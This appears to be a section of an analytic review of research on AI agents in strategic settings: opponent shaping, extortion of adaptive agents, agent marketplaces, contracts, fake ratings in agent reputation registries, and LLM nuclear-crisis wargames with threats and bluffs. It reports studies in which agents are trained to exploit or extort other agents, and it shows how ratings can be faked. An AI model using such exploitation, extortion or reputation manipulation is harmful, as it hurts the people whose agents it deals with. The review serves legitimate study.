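### Steering an opponent that learns

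An opponent can also exploit the way an agent learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model. One agent, the learner, adjusted its weights after every 20-round game to raise its own score, and treated its opponent as fixed. The other, the shaper, adjusted its weights only after five such games, so its training rewarded moves that changed the learner's later behaviour to the shaper's benefit. The shaper's prompt also included a count of how often each outcome had occurred.

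The researchers compared this with pairs of ordinary learners. These are average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (one player wins if the choices match, the other if they differ) | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken (going straight beats swerving, but both lose badly if neither swerves) | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
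| Stag hunt (both do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer) | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a shaper that values mutual cooperation most | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents cooperated a lot at first. The shaper then sharply reduced its cooperation, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and later let it decline slowly. By the end, the learner was cooperating in nearly every round while the shaper nearly always defected. A program that always defected would have earned at least 1 point a round, ten times as much as the learner.

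The last two rows show that steering can also help the learner. Without a shaper, 90% of the pairs in the stag hunt settled for hares, but with one, they consistently hunted stags. So what happens to a learner depends largely on its opponent's goal.

Both agents had to answer with a single token and could not talk to each other. The payoffs come from games played after training stopped, so they don't show whether the learner would eventually have stopped cooperating. Most agents in use today also have fixed weights, which this kind of steering cannot change.

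But an agent with fixed weights may still be exploitable if it adapts within a game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues showed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) with small sequence models, which are not language models but also predict what comes next from what came before. They trained an agent on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against many simple strategies, until it could work out its opponent's strategy during a game and play the best response. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by cooperating just enough that the frozen agent's best response was to give in, and taking the larger share of the payoff.

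An agent that updates faster against an extorter gives in sooner. To resist, the agent has to consider what the opponent learns from its concessions. For example, it could refuse any deal below a fixed minimum, even when accepting would leave it better off in the short term.

Adapting can help agents cooperate, so the risk of exploitation is not enough reason to avoid it. When Weis and colleagues had two extorters play each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. The ability to adapt made the agents exploitable, but it also gave each of them a reason to treat the other better. Agents that had trained only against each other, and not also against a variety of simple strategies, both ended up defecting.

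### Agents that trade for people

Early experiments with agents that buy and sell for people show that models differ clearly in bargaining skill, but they don't test whether agents learn whom to trust. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, all now old, bargain over electronics, vehicles and property with real retail prices. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. Some buyers spent more than their budgets or paid above the retail price, and some sellers accepted less than the goods had cost them.

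Each negotiation stood alone. The buyer's instructions gave the retail price, its budget and the product's features, but nothing about the seller's past conduct.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents based on Claude traded real goods for real money on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, the agents had $100 per employee to spend and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without asking the employees to approve each one. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market, two of which mixed its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, with the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

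Anthropic does not describe any ratings or other record of how a counterpart had behaved in earlier deals. The agents had little need for one because their owners were colleagues who met to hand over the goods.

A record based on customer satisfaction might not have helped anyway. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 was fair, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. If people can't tell that they got a poor deal, they won't warn others in their reviews.

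Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books, found a different gap in the agents' knowledge. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked pairs of books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly.

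### Contracts instead of trust

An agent may not need to learn whether a counterpart is reliable if some institution makes breaking a promise unprofitable. At the reservoir, a third party could hold A's $5,000 in escrow until B had left the water. B would then gain nothing by cheating, so A could safely buy even from a stranger.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such arrangements in four games where each player is tempted to take advantage of the others. The six models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models that earned more gradually replaced the others.

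| Arrangement | Average payoff | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with their records and those of their past partners | 23% | – |
| New partners each round, with only their own records | 32% | – |
| Same partner every round | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| A contract with payments that depend on actions | 80% | 100% |

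The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why contracts work. In one version, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its victim 2. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so neither has to predict the other.

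In the experiment, the models proposed contracts, voted on them and then decided whether to accept the winning contract. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

Records of strangers' conduct helped much less, although the theory allows full cooperation in that case too. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which gives an agent little reason to build a good record. Adding information about the partners' own past partners reduced cooperation further, perhaps because the models handled the longer history badly.

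Contracts also have limits. The software tracked exactly what each player did and made every payment automatically. In a real dispute about water, someone would have to measure the reservoir and make B pay.

A contract can also favor one side, so an agent still has to judge the terms even when enforcement means it no longer has to judge whether its partner will keep its word. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% on the same scale, more than its share if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned 56% and GPT-4o 45%. The researchers remark that Claude was sometimes too nice.

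### Buying or abandoning a reputation

*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) points out that AI agents can collect and summarise feedback after each transaction, which could make shared records easier to keep. One large public system is ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It launched in January 2026, and by mid-May the three blockchains that used it most had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings.

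Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that agents could not rely on those ratings. An agent's owner cannot rate it from their own account but can do so from a new one. On each blockchain, at least 98% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. One more top rating, costing between a quarter of a cent and six cents, was enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90.

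Destroying a reputation was just as cheap, because the system set almost no limit on the size of a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single extra rating can move the average to any target *t*:

extra rating = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Using the median instead of the average would protect against a single extreme rating, but not against a flood of fake ones.

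Many ratings may already be fake. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, because their accounts were first funded from the same source as other reviewers' accounts. This is indirect evidence, since unrelated customers of one cryptocurrency exchange could also share a source of funds. Removing the flagged reviewers would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base with no ratings.

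According to the standard's specification, users should choose reviewers they trust instead of averaging everyone's ratings. The researchers found that no system for rating reviewers existed yet. The sums at risk were also small. Among the agents the researchers could match to payments on Base, the median had received only 70 cents.

Even if ratings are honest, an agent with a bad record can register again under a new identity. Owners can also transfer a registered identity, so a cheat could buy one with a good record instead of spending months building that record. At the reservoir, B can't easily pretend to be a different farm, which makes A's record of B more useful than a similar record of an online agent.

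*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting how much money agents can risk on the strength of a reputation. Each agent sets limits on how much money it would trust others with, and these limits form a network. A cheat can create any number of false identities that vouch for one another, but this does not raise the total that honest agents have agreed to risk on the group. If the honest farms had together been willing to risk only $300 on B, inventing more customers could not have raised that to $5,000.

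## What does it mean for deterrence?

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by threatening to harm it if it does. A threat works only if it changes what the opponent expects to happen.

Suppose B warns that it will shut the valve that feeds A's canal if A takes more than its share of the reservoir tomorrow. The extra water is worth 3 points to A, and A would lose 10 points if B shut the valve. If A thinks that B will follow through with probability *p*, A should hold back when 10*p* is more than 3, which means when *p* is above 0.3. The warning has worked if it raises A's estimate from 0.1 to 0.5, but not if the estimate stays at 0.1, even if A holds back for some other reason.

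A must also believe that holding back will keep the valve open. If *q* is the chance that B will shut it anyway, A should hold back only when:

10(*p* − *q*) > 3

With *q* at 0.25, *p* has to be above 0.55 for the threat to deter A. So A can believe a threat and still ignore it, either because it expects to suffer whatever it does or because it has too much to gain by going ahead.

Compellence, a term coined by the strategist Thomas Schelling, means using a threat to make an opponent stop or undo something it has started. If B demanded back water that A had already pumped, it would be trying to compel A. When compellence succeeds, the opponent visibly gives way. Successful deterrence is much harder to count because nothing happens.

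### How threats fared in the nuclear crisis simulation

In Payne's simulation, opponents seldom moved down the escalation ladder after a threat or a nuclear strike:

| What a player did | Number of cases | Opponent de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear-level action, from nuclear signalling (125) upwards | 268 | 25% |
| An action at or above a tactical nuclear strike (450) | 28 | 14% |
| A conditional threat, such as "if you advance, I will respond" | 285 | 27% |

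Elsewhere, the paper gives a figure of 18% for actions at 450 or above, without giving the number of cases or explaining the difference. A single case could account for it, since four cases in 28 is 14% and five is 18%. Payne calls these actions uses of tactical nuclear weapons, but the range also includes step 850, a threat to destroy cities. The count leaves out any action that ended the game, because the opponent had no turn to respond.

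Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but he measured something closer to compellence. He counts the other 73% of conditional threats as failures, including those where the opponent stayed at the same level. If a player threatened to retaliate against any further advance and its opponent then advanced no further, the threat would have worked, but Payne would count it as a failure.

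The rates also need a baseline, but Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. A player that repeated its last action half the time, and otherwise moved up or down equally often, would de-escalate on 25% of turns without any threats.

For GPT-5.2, there would be little to compare, because it threatened its opponent on about 86% of its turns. It made 241 of the tournament's 285 conditional threats over roughly 280 turns. The software prompted it for a conditional statement every turn, which may have encouraged this. When a threat comes almost every turn, whatever the sender plans to do, the opponent has little reason to change its expectations.

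Opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's 34 such threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's. Payne argues that opponents learned to take Claude's threats seriously while discounting GPT-5.2's. The comparison neither supports this argument nor rules it out, because with so few threats from Claude, its true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 46%.

### Disbelieved, or believed and ignored?

Some threats failed because the opponent had learned not to believe them. In one alliance crisis, GPT-5.2 threatened "appropriate measures" if Claude advanced further or used nuclear weapons. Claude used a nuclear weapon that same turn. It noted that GPT-5.2 had retreated from a nuclear threat to mere signalling three turns earlier, and concluded that GPT-5.2 lacked "true resolve". This forecast was correct, and Claude pressed on and won.

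Payne concludes from GPT-5.2's games without a deadline that its reputation for restraint invited pressure. Opponents often rated its resolve highly, but they had learned to expect restraint. A player that reliably does what it says will not deter opponents if it announces only mild actions.

Restraint could plausibly have made opponents more aggressive, but the evidence for this is weak. In the alliance scenario, Claude's game against GPT-5.2 peaked at 575 on the escalation ladder, while its game against Gemini, which was much less restrained, peaked at 850. Claude may have exploited GPT-5.2's restraint without having to escalate as far.

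Other threats failed even though the opponent believed them. In the game between two copies of Claude, one copy was 3.95 points behind by turn 5, close to the five-point deficit that meant defeat. It wrote that its opponent had "high credibility" and would probably launch deep conventional strikes. It reasoned that it could not win a conventional contest, so it turned to nuclear signalling. On turn 7, it wrote that the opponent had already shown it would use nuclear weapons. It then won the game by threatening the opponent's cities (850) while the opponent chose a lesser nuclear threat (350).

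In terms of the valve example, *p* was high but giving way looked no safer. Payne describes a "credibility trap", in which high mutual credibility speeds up escalation. His three games between copies of the same model don't show this:

| Players | Credibility | First reached the nuclear level | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claudes | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| Two GPT-5.2s | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
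| Two Geminis | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The pair with low credibility reached the nuclear level first, and one of the two pairs with high credibility never went beyond nuclear signalling. The games also used different scenarios. Payne writes that the Claudes reached nuclear use by turn 4, but the table seems to record the first nuclear signal, since it has an entry for GPT-5.2's game, which had no nuclear strikes. On turn 5, one of the Claudes still said that both sides had entered "nuclear signaling territory". The Claude game does show that high credibility doesn't always prevent escalation.

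A third group of failures came at deadlines, when an opponent relied on a pattern that no longer applied, as in the Regime Survival game. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude wrote that desperation might change GPT-5.2's behaviour, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 chose 850 and won.

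Only the deadline cases look much like a failure to learn, and even in those the opponents had learned the earlier pattern correctly. In most of the other well-documented failures, the opponent either rightly dismissed the threat or believed it but had reasons to defy it. The published rates don't show what each opponent forecast after each threat, so they can't show how many failures each explanation accounts for.

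### Rules, roles and accidents

The rules of the simulation gave players strong reasons to defy threats. A player that backed down while its opponent held firm lost territory immediately. Provoking the opponent did a player less harm. If both sides used tactical nuclear weapons, each lost about 23% of its conventional forces that turn. A player about to lose at a deadline had nothing more to lose by escalating.

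Threats also earned territory whether or not the opponent believed them, so a player could win by making threats that had no effect on its opponent. Until either side took an action at 450 or above, the software counted a threat against cities as 350 when it calculated territory. After that, it counted the threat as 850, more than the 450 for an actual tactical strike.

The rules also did not guarantee retaliation, which is central to nuclear deterrence in the real world. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn, so a player that launched alone could win before its victim could reply.

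No player chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The prompts make this less puzzling. Players in the alliance scenario were told that appearing weak would cause a "cascade of defections", and players in the first-strike scenario were told that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". A concession would also have widened the gap that determined how much territory changed hands.

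The assigned roles influenced how players talked about threats. The prompt described one state's leader as "unpredictable", with an "intuitive with bravado" decision-making style. Payne quotes three passages to show that Gemini used unpredictability as a strategy, but according to his own footnote, the first comes from Claude playing that leader. In it, Claude refers to "my unpredictable reputation" on turn 1, before it could have earned one. Another passage, from Gemini, repeats the phrase "intuitive with bravado" from the prompt.

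Payne replies that every model played both leaders, and that models given the same profiles behaved very differently. He reports that Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns, Claude on 14% and GPT-5.2 on none. This is good evidence that the roles did not fully determine the models' behavior. But a prompt can make every model more aggressive and still leave differences between them, and he does not report results separately for each role.

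Accidents probably had less effect on the de-escalation rates. An accident could turn an intended step down into a step up only if the intended action was still at the nuclear level, and then with a probability of at most 15%. Even if every intended step down had faced a 15% risk of being cancelled by an accident, players would have intended to de-escalate after about 29% of nuclear-level actions instead of 25%. Accidents could still weaken deterrence, because an opponent that might suffer an accidental strike after backing down has less reason to back down.

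### Threats and promises in other games

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested a simpler conflict. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Attacking alone was the best outcome for an agent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being attacked while doing nothing. Four models played 20 games each under every condition:

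| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, unknown length, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 100% |

Messages seem to have made agents more peaceful, but not by giving them something to learn from. Of the 34 wars in games with messages, 33 began in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages. The chance to communicate, or the change in the prompt, must have made the difference. In the games without messages, 51 of the 52 wars between two agents with no known deadline also began immediately, so there was no record to misread. Since an attack ended the game, no agent could threaten to retaliate later either.

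The models behaved in almost the opposite way to how they did in Payne's games without a deadline. GPT-5 was the most warlike, with 96.3% of its games ending in war across all four conditions, and Claude Sonnet was the least, with 32.5%. In two-agent games, Sonnet never went to war when the length was unknown but always did when it knew when the game would end. The versions were not identical, but these results are a good reason not to treat a model's restraint or aggression in one simulation as a fixed trait.

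In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models play 54 matches of a war game in which each side could secretly collect uranium for a bomb. Near the end of matches, 47 of the 168 messages from eventual losers (28%) contained a threat or boast. Ricci calls this bluffing, but the count came from a search for words such as "launch", "defeat" and "you will", which doesn't show that the senders were unable to do what they threatened.

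Winners used the same kind of language in 46 of 168 messages (27%), so the tone carried almost no information about whether the sender was winning or losing. If a reader initially thought the two were equally likely, seeing a threat would raise the estimated chance that the sender was losing to only 47/93, or 50.5%. An opponent could therefore ignore such messages without failing to learn.

One specific threat did work. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb, and demanded a draw. It had 24. GLM, which had only 11, judged the threat credible and accepted. This was compellence and involved a slight bluff, but the bluff was realistic because DeepSeek was close to being able to launch.

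Players rejected or ignored 56 of 59 ultimatums to surrender. A player scored 0.5 points for surrendering, 0 for losing and 3 for winning. Leaving draws aside, it should therefore have surrendered only if its chance of winning was below about one in six. Many refusals may have been sensible, even from players who believed the threat.

In the 46 matches that ended with a nuclear launch, the loser never launched a bomb. Ricci first called this a failure of deterrence but withdrew the description because launches were secret. A player had no warning that one was coming, so the threat could not deter it.

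The same problem affects some models' reasons for keeping nuclear weapons ready. *To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replayed 130 tense moments from the strategy game Civilization V with 13 models, which could raise or lower a 0-to-100 setting that authorised nuclear use. In a sample of reasoning that mentioned ethics, about half the passages cited credible deterrence. But the setting was an instruction to software controlling the player's own forces, so raising it would not by itself send a message to a rival.

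Removing the written reasons for earlier decisions lowered the setting by about 7 points on average. Another model had often written those reasons. An agent's notes may therefore prolong a confrontation even when the agent reading them would have judged the situation more calmly on its own.

### The dispute over real crises

Panda and Reddie (2026), specialists in nuclear policy and wargaming, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide data about language models, not about people. They regard wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure. On this view, the finding that threats rarely worked in Payne's simulation is weak evidence about whether a human leader would back down.

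One proposed reason models might escalate is the text they are trained on. The best-known books on nuclear strategy deal mainly with threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn mostly from the threats.

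This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. GPT-5.2 was restrained in many of Payne's games and Sonnet was peaceful in many of Chupilkin's, even though developers presumably trained them on much of the same strategic writing.

Payne replies to this kind of criticism in his paper. He accepts that 21 games are too few to establish every finding and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But he argues that simulations could help test theories of strategy if researchers first establish where models reason like people and where they don't. He adds that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, so how models behave matters in its own right. Panda and Reddie largely agree that studying "machine psychology" is valuable, but disagree with him mainly over using the results to understand human crises.

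Comparisons with people are still limited. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices as students in four policy exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. The models' explanations emphasised cooperation and stability and included little reasoning about adversaries, but their actions became more severe in the second round. The exercises had no nuclear options, so they can't show whether the models would have chosen one.

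The simulations' results depend heavily on how researchers pose the question, which limits them even as evidence about AI advisers. Chen and colleagues point out that scripted crises can draw attention to nuclear escalation by making it an obvious choice. They cite a 2025 replication of an earlier wargame in which asking models to think privately about de-escalation substantially reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The study instead asked models to choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10 in a fictional dispute, where 10 meant a launch.

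*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* used no opponent or score. It asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend actions in 76 crises written by experts. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

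The models also gave inconsistent advice. The researchers asked each question five times, and for 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not others. If a government followed such advice, its threats might depend partly on which answer the model happened to give. A rival that studied the government's record carefully could still have trouble learning which threats to believe.
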